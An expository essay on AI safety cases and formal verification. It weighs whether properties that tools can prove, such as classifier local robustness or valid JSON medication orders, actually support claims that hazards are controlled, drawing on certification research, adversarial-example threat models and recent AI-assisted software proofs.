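# Safety properties chosen because they can be checked

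## Hazards, safety claims and the properties a machine can check

Software tools can prove certain statements about an AI system for every input in a given set, which testing one input at a time cannot do when the set is very large or infinite. Most of the statements they can prove are narrow. For example, a tool may prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when its input changes very slightly, or that a program's output always has a valid format. People who argue that a system is safe often base their argument on such statements, although the harms they want to rule out are events like a crash or an overdose. Critics say this practice draws attention away from the hazards. Defenders say it is the right place to start, and others accept it only where the developer argues separately that the proved statement is relevant to the harm.

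### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a patient receiving ten times the right dose of a drug. Engineers rank hazards by risk, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Sometimes a design change can remove a hazard. Otherwise, engineers try to lower the probability or severity of the harm, and a named person has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

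A safety case is the argument that this work has made the system safe enough for a stated use. The British Ministry of Defence, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A case for a drug-ordering program on an adult ward therefore does not carry over to a ward for newborns, where the right doses are far smaller. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed, including the car industry and healthcare. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

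In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that to show a system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. They add that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments like this for the most capable AI systems. Evidence is data or a result, such as a test log or a proof. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the broadest claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

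A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between.

### What a verifier's answer means

A property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. A specification is one or more properties written in a formal language that a program can process. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or to find an input that violates it.

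Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual form of the problem. The verifier takes three inputs:

- S, a model of the system;
- E, a model of the environment in which the system works;
- Φ, the property that the system must satisfy when it works in that environment.

The verifier combines S and E and returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, meaning a case in which it fails. In practice, it may also run out of time and return neither.

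The problem is simpler for a neural network on its own. A condition P on the inputs replaces the environment, and the property becomes a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question as whether P(x) ⇒ Q(f\*(x)) for every input x. The proof is about f\*, a copy of the trained network f translated into a standard file format that verifiers can read. The two can also differ in their arithmetic, since a verifier may reason about exact real numbers where the running program rounds.

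A "yes" means only that the property holds for that model of the system in that model of the environment. Seshia and colleagues use the example of an automatic emergency brake, with the property that a moving car always stays more than some minimum distance from the objects around it. If the model of the environment contains only other cars, a proof of this property does not cover a child who runs into the road. Nor does it cover ice if the model of the car assumes dry tarmac. Even a car that satisfied the property in every real situation could injure its passengers by braking too hard, because Φ does not include their safety.

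### Properties that tools can check

For some conventional programs an engineer can prove that the code computes exactly the right mathematical function. Alan Turing did this for a short factorial program in 1949. As Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains, the same ambition is unrealistic for most neural networks, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. Researchers fall back on narrower properties, and the one they have studied most is local robustness. A network F is locally robust at an input x, with tolerance ε, if

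for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

Here x is one given input, such as a photograph, x′ is any altered version of it, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration. In words, no alteration of size ε or less changes the network's answer.

A two-pixel example shows what a proof of this involves. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the size of an alteration is the larger of the two changes in brightness. The classifier computes the score 2a − b, where a and b are the brightnesses of the first and second pixels, and answers "cat" if the score is above 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 0.9, so the classifier answers "cat".

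With ε = 0.1, the first pixel can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, which allows infinitely many images. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as the tolerance permits, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. Since this is above 0.5, one calculation proves that the classifier answers "cat" for every image in the range. With ε = 0.2, the property no longer holds. The image (0.4, 0.5) is a counterexample because it is within the tolerance but scores 0.3, so the classifier answers "dog".

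A real network contains many units that respond differently in different parts of the input range, so nobody can read the worst case off the formula this easily. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that deciding exactly whether a property holds is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. All known methods for such problems can become impractically slow as the network grows. A property therefore counts as checkable only if an existing verifier or test can settle it with an acceptable amount of computation.

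The calculation doesn't use the correct label. If the two-pixel image showed a dog, the same arithmetic would prove that the classifier is wrong about it and stays wrong under every small change.

An output format constraint specifies the form an output must take, such as valid JSON (a common text format made up of named fields and their values) that contains certain fields. An output can satisfy the constraint even if the values are wrong.

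Verification researchers also distinguish open-loop from closed-loop properties. An open-loop property concerns a single input and output of a controller, not what the controlled system does next. A well-known example is that a neural network advising aircraft on avoiding collisions must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A closed-loop property, such as the braking car's minimum distance, concerns how the controller and the physical system behave together over time.

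### The hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant built on a language model. A doctor types a request, and the assistant writes a medication order as a JSON file with fields for the patient, drug, dose, unit, route and frequency. The hospital's ordering software reads the file and sends it to the pharmacy. The hazard is that a patient receives the wrong dose, for example if the doctor asks for 5 milligrams of morphine and the order is for 50.

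It is easy to check that each of this assistant's orders is valid JSON with all fields filled. A developer can even guarantee this by blocking any next symbol that would break the format while the model writes. In the three-part form, S is a model of the software that produces the orders, E is every request a doctor might type, and Φ is the format property. A "yes" would therefore cover even requests that no tester would think of. But Φ does not check whether the dose is correct, so an order for 50 milligrams and an order for 5 milligrams both satisfy it.

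Existing health-data standards have the same limit. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, says a program can check that a record has the right structure, that each field holds a permitted number of values, that the values are of the right type and that the codes are valid. It warns that the methods it lists can validate only "the computable aspects of conformance", and it makes human inspection the final arbiter of any disagreement.

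The right maximum dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, which the hospital keeps in a different record from the order. This limits what a developer could gain by adding a maximum dose to the schema, the file of rules that a JSON document has to meet. Under the draft standard *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a validator must not accept or reject a document based on anything except the schema and the document, and any look-up of outside data is left to a separate program. Copying the weight into the order would help little, because most of the rules in the schema language apply without reference to data elsewhere in the same document.

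The hospital's safety case, reduced to its bones, is a small tree:

- Top claim: the assistant is safe enough to write medication orders on the adult wards.
  - Hazard claim: wrong doses caused by the assistant's orders are rare enough to accept.
    - Property claim: every order is valid JSON with all fields filled. The evidence is the verifier's proof. *A tool checks this step.*
    - Linking claim: if every order is valid JSON with all fields filled, the assistant causes no wrong doses, or fewer of them. *No tool checks this step.*

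A linking claim is a claim that a named hazard cannot occur, or is less likely, if the checked property holds. The hospital's linking claim is partly true. An order without a unit leaves a nurse to guess between milligrams and micrograms, which differ by a factor of a thousand, and a format check that requires a unit removes the guess. The check does not catch a dose that is ten times too high but has the correct unit. How much the property reduces the hazard depends on what causes wrong doses in that hospital, which the proof does not cover. Even if the linking claim is true, the hazard claim may be unsupported, because there may still be too many wrong doses after the reduction.

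### Looking where the light is better

The worry about such arguments is that people search where searching is easy. Social scientists call this fault of method the streetlight effect, after an old joke. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the joke to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man says he lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in the square because the light is better there. O'Toole also found a 1932 version in a scouting magazine, in which nobody is drunk, and a 1945 version in a joke dictionary, with the now familiar drunk under a lamppost.

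Verification researchers openly acknowledge such choices. Albarghouthi says that the later parts of the textbook cover only properties that fit particular algorithms, and reports a common view among colleagues that specification is harder than verification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that work on machine learning often equates safety with robustness to altered inputs, and that formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern meaning because these typically cannot be expressed mathematically.

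The restriction does no harm in a textbook. But a decision depends on a safety case, so its readers need to know what the argument establishes when its author picked the properties because a tool could check them. It can establish something, although the joke suggests it establishes nothing. The man in Copley Square knows that the bill is somewhere else, but a developer who proves a format property usually does not know how much of the hazard the property covers. The missing unit shows that such a property can cover part of the hazard.

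Two other faults can look similar. One is a wrong proof, where the verifier reports that the property holds but it fails in the running system. A bug in the verifier or a difference between the network and its translated copy can cause this. Better tools and a more faithful model would fix a wrong proof but not a badly chosen property. The other fault is a property that holds trivially. In the draft JSON standard, the schema "true" accepts every JSON document, so passing it shows nothing about what the document contains. Similarly, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere. A reviewer can expose this fault by asking whether a plainly bad system would also pass.

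The hospital's format property may have neither fault. The proof may be sound and the formal model faithful, and the property is strict enough that a language model writing freely could violate it, but the order for 50 milligrams of morphine would still pass.

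## The view that checkable properties draw assurance away from the hazards

Critics of this kind of evidence think that a sound proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for the hazard. They have argued this mainly about the local robustness of image classifiers, but their reasoning also applies to a format check on medication orders.

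### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a recent version of the argument, about certified classifiers, in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. For each image, a certified classifier returns a label and, where it can, a radius within which no alteration changes that label. This radius, called a certificate, amounts to a proof of local robustness at that one image.

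Research papers usually describe the radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has designed to make the classifier err. Cullen and colleagues object that this is true only if the label was right to begin with. What the method really computes is a lower bound on

r\* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

the distance from the image x to the nearest image x′ with a different label. As in the two-pixel example, the correct label plays no part. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier reads it as a speed limit. The classifier may well certify "speed limit", and the nearest image with a different label may be the original picture of the stop sign.

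According to their Theorem 1, a certificate of any size may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the input. The group had already made this observation in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023). They illustrate the theorem with a variant of the classifier that labels every image "cat". This variant favours the same class with a probability of 0.75, whatever the input.

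The numbers show how such a classifier earns its certificates. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With two classes the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a radius of about 0.67σ, leaving aside a small allowance for sampling error. Every image gets this certificate, including one of pure static. If half of the images belong to each class, the classifier is wrong half of the time. In the same way, an assistant that answered every request with one valid order for 5 milligrams of morphine would pass the hospital's format check.

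Altered images do not always get smaller certificates than untouched ones. Cullen and colleagues say that they may, since altered images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, but note that no theory guarantees it. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) had already presented an attack designed to give mislabelled images large certificates. It makes changes that are too large for the certificate to cover but so smooth and so even across the colours that people barely notice them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the mislabelled images got larger certificates on average than the untouched ones. Results on the larger photographs of ImageNet were mixed, and the untouched images mostly had the larger certificates. In every case the certificate was correct as a statement about distance.

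Sometimes the property even requires a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven, for 87% of test images, to give the right answer and keep it under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The researchers made such images and asked people to label them. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. Part of the trouble is that 0.4 is a large tolerance. At 0.3, the best attack changed people's reading of 26% of the images, against 88% at 0.4. But a better measure of distance is hard to find. The researchers also proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with human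 labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

A certificate also covers only one way of measuring the size of a change, which is the subject of Cullen and colleagues' Theorem 2. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. If a certificate covers every change of up to 0.5 in ordinary straight-line distance, an attacker who shifts all the values at once leaves the certified region when each shift exceeds 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is a little over two of the 256 brightness steps in a normal image file. The certificate does not rule out an attack outside that region, though one need not exist.

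Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They warn that a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection. They also want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access, because an attacker who sees a certificate learns where not to search.

### A safety case with no place for local robustness

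Safety engineers had reached a similar view five years earlier. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report on TIGARS, a British and Japanese project. They first outlined a safety case for a self-driving vehicle, from claims about the whole vehicle down to claims about its machine-learning components, and then looked for the evidence each claim would need. One claim was that a component's required behaviour is properly defined and that the component behaves that way on the road.

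In the project's note on formal verification, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan asked what existing proofs could add to such a claim. They wrote that they "fail to see the claim" that local robustness, which they call pointwise robustness, could support. They said researchers worked on it because it was "the only ML oriented specification". Khlaaf and Ryan wanted evidence on seven attributes: functionality, performance, reliability, operability, robustness, availability and security. Researchers had written a checkable specification for only one kind of robustness and for none of the other attributes.

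They give several reasons for leaving out local robustness. A proof of local robustness applies around particular images, and nobody can list in advance the images a car's camera will record. A proof for 10,000 test photographs covers 10,000 small neighbourhoods, and the next frame may lie in none of them. The size of the neighbourhoods, ε, is also arbitrary, since nothing about road traffic determines it.

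Numerical distance also does not match how similar images look to people. Khlaaf and Ryan reproduce a set of pictures that are all equally far from one original, although some look nearly identical to it and others look badly damaged. So no choice of ε will separate the changes a classifier should ignore from those it should react to.

Their other reasons concern the threat that local robustness protects against, which is someone who receives an image and has to alter it so slightly that no human would notice. They found no real example of this in the literature, and a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign instead. The papers also did not explain how the verification methods would work in a system that must respond in real time.

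Khlaaf and Ryan do not object to convenient tools. They ran a commercial bug finder on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images. A bug finder also checks whatever its makers could program it to check, but they could describe how each bug it found might matter in a vehicle. For example, careless handling of memory could load wrong but plausible numbers into the network, and a conflict over shared image data could make the program miss an object. They also expected proofs to be useful for the part of a vehicle that plans its movements, where engineers can write down requirements more easily than for vision. For local robustness, they could not name a safety claim that it would support. This is the judgement of two experienced engineers, who ran no experiment to test it, but anyone with a safety case can check whether local robustness supports a claim in it.

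### Attackers with easier options

The point about stop signs comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defending classifiers against small changes assumed much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. To see which real attackers face such rules, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each is free to submit and looked for a plausible case of each type.

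| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that no human can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine to a human | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
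| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

The standard game most closely resembles the case for which they found no example, and even that match is poor. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible to people but usually counts as a large change under the distance measures that verifiers use.

Papers on defences did mention real threats, and Gilmer and colleagues examined them. An attacker can knock a stop sign over or put a bag on it, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs in any case. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray meant to make the number plate unreadable in photographs. Malware writers can rewrite their programs freely and have no reason to start from a random sample. Every classifier also makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a patient attacker can submit unaltered images until one is misclassified. Many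 of the defences made this easier by increasing the number of such mistakes.

They also ran a small experiment on the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had beaten under the standard rules. When they altered only the background and left the digit easy to read, the defended classifier got every image wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half of the time they caused an error in six or fewer attempts.

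The game's history helps to explain the mismatch. In earlier work, Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped introduce the fixed limit on the size of changes. According to the paper, the limit was meant to create a toy problem in which results would be easy to measure, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. But the best solutions optimised the measure directly and did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow adds in a note that research on small changes can still be valuable as basic science.

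Other researchers soon disputed whether real attackers ever need invisible changes. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, reply that ad-blocking software is a perfect example of a case where they do. An advertising network can study the blocker's classifier in detail, has to get a particular advertisement past it, and does not want the user to notice anything. Voting may be another example. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, imagine an attacker who tampers with ballot printers so that marks too faint for voters to notice make a classifier read an empty bubble as filled. The scenario is hypothetical, and they tested it on classifiers they had trained themselves.

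The critics' answer has held up elsewhere. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, the calculation behind most small-change attacks, to evade software that detects intrusions into computer networks. The two known exceptions show that the claim that no security problem fits the standard game was too strong, but they are narrow, and neither involves cars or patients.

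### The argument in premises

With the details of image classifiers removed, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A safety case has to show that particular hazards are unlikely enough to accept. *This follows from the definition of a safety case.*
2. People choose the properties they prove mainly because a tool can prove them. *Empirical.*
3. A system can satisfy a property chosen in this way and still cause the harm. *A matter of logic, which one example settles. How often it happens is empirical.*
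4. Readers take the proof as a sign that the hazard is under control. *Empirical.*
5. Work on the proof uses up effort that would otherwise go into the hazard. *Empirical.*
6. Therefore, proofs of such properties leave the hazards with less scrutiny than they would have had without them.

The critics' conclusion holds only if proving checkable properties misleads readers or diverts effort from the hazards. If it does neither, the critics have shown only that some proofs contribute little to safety, which is a much milder complaint.

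The evidence for the empirical premises is uneven. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most existing verification work uses local robustness as the specification, especially for classifiers. This doesn't show why researchers chose that property, and they might have thought it important. Cullen and colleagues give reasons for the claims about readers and effort, but no measurements. They write that a false sense of security "could divert attention" from other protection.

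In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification as a way to end the contest between new attacks and new defences, but they concede that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences. If few companies use certificates, few can have dropped other precautions because of them, which counts against this view.

The argument applies to benchmark scores as well as formal proofs. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that scores can become the actual grounds for releasing a system while missing the failures that matter most in practice. A score is easier to obtain than a proof and guarantees less, so if the criticism of proofs is right, scores should be at least as worrying.

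### The reply that nobody overclaims

A defender can answer that a certificate states its conditions, including its radius and its measure of distance, so anyone who reads more into it is at fault. Cullen and colleagues consider a version of this reply, which holds that certificates are for now a tool for specialists and that researchers are not responsible for public expectations. They respond that people who do not know the conditions also hear words like "guarantee" and "certified". They accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but expect the way people present certificates to cancel much of the benefit.

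The way verification papers introduce their subject gives the critics some support. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) opens with vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis as settings where errors are intolerable, and a few paragraphs later names local robustness as the most widely studied property. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls local robustness "a widely studied safety property". That phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because in verification "safety property" is a technical term for any requirement that a system never does some specified bad thing, whether or not anyone could be hurt. A hospital manager who reads the term in a safety case is unlikely to know that a specialist who uses it may be claiming nothing about accidents.

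The reply has a more basic problem in a safety case, where the author has to say which claim the proof supports. If the hospital's developer uses the proof of valid JSON to support the claim that wrong doses are rare, the developer is also asserting that the one is evidence for the other, which no tool has checked. If the developer claims only that the orders are valid JSON, the developer hasn't overclaimed, but the claim about wrong doses has no evidence.

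## The view that checkable properties are the right place to start

Defenders of checkable properties can agree that proving that output is valid JSON does not show wrong doses are rare. They still think developers should prove the JSON is valid, for several independent reasons. Some treat such properties as a minimum that every safe system must meet, and value a proof because no later attack can overturn it. People who verify ordinary software add that a proof can remove an entire type of fault, and that tools built for easy properties later handle harder ones.

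### A minimum that every safe system must meet

Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for any classifier in a security-critical role. They call a model conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for its answer. Their example of an unsound model is a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, which it may do because tennis balls often appeared with dogs in its training photographs. If a change that means nothing to a person alters the label, the model must be relying on something meaningless, so every adversarial example is evidence that the model is unsound.

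The critics point out that numerical distance matches human judgement poorly. Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally enough for a proof. A developer could train a second network to judge whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues also expect methods based on distance to carry over to other changes. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a lot, putting the result outside the usual distance limit. Researchers can instead describe the rotation by its angle and prove that the label stays the same for every angle up to some bound.

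They also address the problem of certificates for wrong labels by counting only certificates for correct ones. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a tool proves local robustness. If half the images show cats, the classifier that labels everything "cat" gets a certificate for every image but a verified robust accuracy of only 50%. Apart from sampling error, an attacker who stays within the tolerance ε cannot push the classifier's accuracy below this figure.

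The theorem behind that guarantee requires that images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that no change of size ε alters what an image shows. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard image collections meet the first condition. The handwritten digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study violate the second when ε is 0.4, so a classifier with a verified robust accuracy of 87% still disagreed with people about most of the images altered by hand. The guarantee therefore depends on a choice of ε that the proof cannot justify.

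Suppose that a property really is necessary, so that every safe system has it. A system that fails the check is then unsafe, and a buyer can reject it without further work. The value of a pass depends on how many unsafe systems also pass:

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) / P(pass).

If 10% of the assistants offered to the hospital are safe and 20% pass, a pass raises the chance that an assistant is safe from 10% to 50%. If 95% pass, the chance rises to only about 10.5%. A format check is likely to be this uninformative, because a developer can force almost any language model to write valid JSON. Local robustness is more selective because, according to Mangal and colleagues, even the largest classifiers still have adversarial examples after standard training.

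It is less clear that local robustness is necessary. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary where its answer changes, and images close to that boundary will fail the check. Someone must therefore decide what share of images has to pass and at what tolerance. Khlaaf and Ryan complained that nothing about road traffic determines the tolerance. A vehicle may also have other sensors that catch a classifier's mistake.

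Mangal and colleagues write that the effect of a robust model on the safety of the larger system is relatively unexplored. They cite research on vision-based control systems in which a more accurate classifier allowed stronger safety guarantees for the whole system. Some models trained for robustness were also more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. This suggests that robustness can help, but it doesn't show that a system without it is unfit for use.

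### Ending the cycle of attack and repair

For years, researchers published defences that withstood every known attack, and other researchers then broke them with new ones. Testing a classifier against known attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack may lower the score. A valid certificate guarantees that no attack within the tolerance, including one not yet invented, can change an image's label, so verified robust accuracy is a lower bound.

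A classifier can also run the check on each image it receives and refuse to answer when the check fails. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε and the altered image passes. The classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of the altered one, including the original, so the attacker has not changed the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because the classifier may have misread the original too. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit the refusals. For a car, failing to read a stop sign may be as dangerous as misreading it.

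The check has to be fast to be useful on the road. Mangal and colleagues report that leading tools for checking an already trained network could take up to five minutes per image and still settled at most 80% of cases on a small network. They prefer to train networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate, which makes the networks easy to certify. If the winning score leads by Δ, and the lead can shrink by at most K for each unit of change in the image, no change smaller than Δ/K can alter the answer.

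The two-pixel classifier shows how quick this is. For the image (0.6, 0.3), the score of 0.9 is 0.4 above the threshold. Changing each pixel by up to t lowers the score by at most 3t, so no change smaller than 0.4/3, or about 0.13, can alter the answer. This agrees with the earlier results, where the property held at 0.1 and failed at 0.2. Standard attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another, have no such limit on their rate of change, so the method would not work on the hospital's assistant without a different design.

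*You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from the formal-methods company Galois, extends the argument to software. It argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next vulnerability.

Critics answer that the contest ends only under the conditions the proof covers. An attacker can still cover the stop sign, and many disturbances involve no attacker. *Science of Safe AI* names rain, fog and physical changes to a scene as the practical problems for vision systems, rather than the bounded changes researchers usually study. A proof also applies to only one version of a system, so a developer who retrains the network or changes the code has to prove the property again.

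Neither point refutes the argument, but both limit the value of permanently ruling out one kind of attack. The benefit is proportional to how often attackers would have used that attack. For ad-blocking software, the benefit may be real. For road signs, Gilmer and colleagues found little reason to think that anyone would bother with invisible changes.

### Removing a whole type of fault

The case is stronger for ordinary software, where engineers know that some easily defined faults cause harm. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This may crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. An engineer can define this fault without knowing what the program is for, and a proof that it never happens rules out a known cause of harm.

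Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew up an agenda for the field from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Ninth in importance was formal verification of security properties, which aims to prevent specific dangerous actions by AI systems, such as sending data out without authorisation. This approach assumes that securing only what engineers can define formally still lowers the overall risk. The ranking records expert opinion and does not measure how much risk such proofs remove. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation.

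In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a joint project with the company Theorem, reported a large test of the approach on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and record any crash. They turned the expected result of each test into a specification, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs that the result holds for every permitted input. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, accepted or rejected each one.

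EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the proofs cover. Each concerns a compiled test program that calls part of a library, and shows that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee has several bounds:

- It applies to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and not to every way of using them.
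- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program must run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor and operating system are mathematical models of a RISC-V chip and of Linux.

The work took a few weeks. It exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are the best evidence for starting with checkable properties, because they were real faults in widely available code and Claude found them while trying to prove such a property.

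A reader who stops at the summary could easily overestimate the guarantee. Anthropic summarises the project as a proof of security properties in 123 libraries, without mentioning the bounds, and its opening paragraph calls for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs". The post discusses limitations in a separate chapter near the end. EconoTimes gives the size limit and the modelled environment under its headline, and adds that the libraries may have other bugs. Anthropic also invited outsiders to check the work and is publishing the specifications it could not prove, which helps readers see where the method failed.

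The choice of property followed the available tests, much as the critics would expect. Fuzz tests look for crashes because a crash is a failure in almost any program. Other faults are harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that bugs in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If the hospital's software filed a correct morphine order under the wrong patient's name, it would not crash or cause a memory error.

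Defenders agree with this reply that other faults remain. If 15 of every 100 wrong doses come from orders without a unit, requiring the right unit leaves 85, which is an improvement as long as errors from other causes do not increase. They might increase if nurses trusted the tidier orders and checked them less carefully. A thief who can no longer use a buffer overflow may look for a logic bug instead, so removing 15% of the weaknesses may prevent fewer than 15% of the thefts. The defenders' argument is therefore stronger for accidents than for attacks, although an attacker who switches may need more time and skill.

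### Reaching harder properties later

Until recently, most software was not proved correct because writing the proofs took too much work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls the work on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. Its team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C code. Langley expects language models to take over much of this work, because it hardly matters what a proof looks like once the statement being proved is correct. Kleppmann (2025) made a similar forecast in *Prediction*, adding that a model's mistakes do little harm because a small, trustworthy program rejects every invalid proof.

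Events in 2026 largely confirmed this. OpenNET reports that, besides the proofs about crashes, the Anthropic project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, conforms to its published standard. Conformance is a much richer property than not crashing, since a program that always returned an empty file would never crash but would not meet the standard. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family harder to model than RISC-V and much more common.

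In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service, down to the instructions that the processor executes. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. This property is close to the hazard of a stranger reading a private conversation, although it does not cover a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone.

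Some researchers want to extend this progress to powerful AI systems themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that AI should search for the proofs, since people would need to trust only the much simpler program that checks them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a proof would require: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that relates the system to both. These researchers aim to prevent the harm itself by developing better tools, and they do not defend narrow properties for their own sake.

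By late 2026, AI models could do the proof-writing part of this plan for substantial pieces of software. But the "world" in the Anthropic and Signal proofs is a processor and the software around it, and the specifications describe how code behaves. Applying the plan to the hospital's assistant would require a model of how patients respond to drugs and a formal definition of an acceptable dose, and none of these projects attempts to provide either.

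Critics therefore doubt that making proofs easier to produce will be enough for the tools to address the hazards. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write for a verification company and welcome AI-written proofs, but they argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In the Signal project, for example, 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor. Lean, which checked the proofs, does not check whether those lines describe the right things, so an error in them could leave a valid proof of the wrong statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

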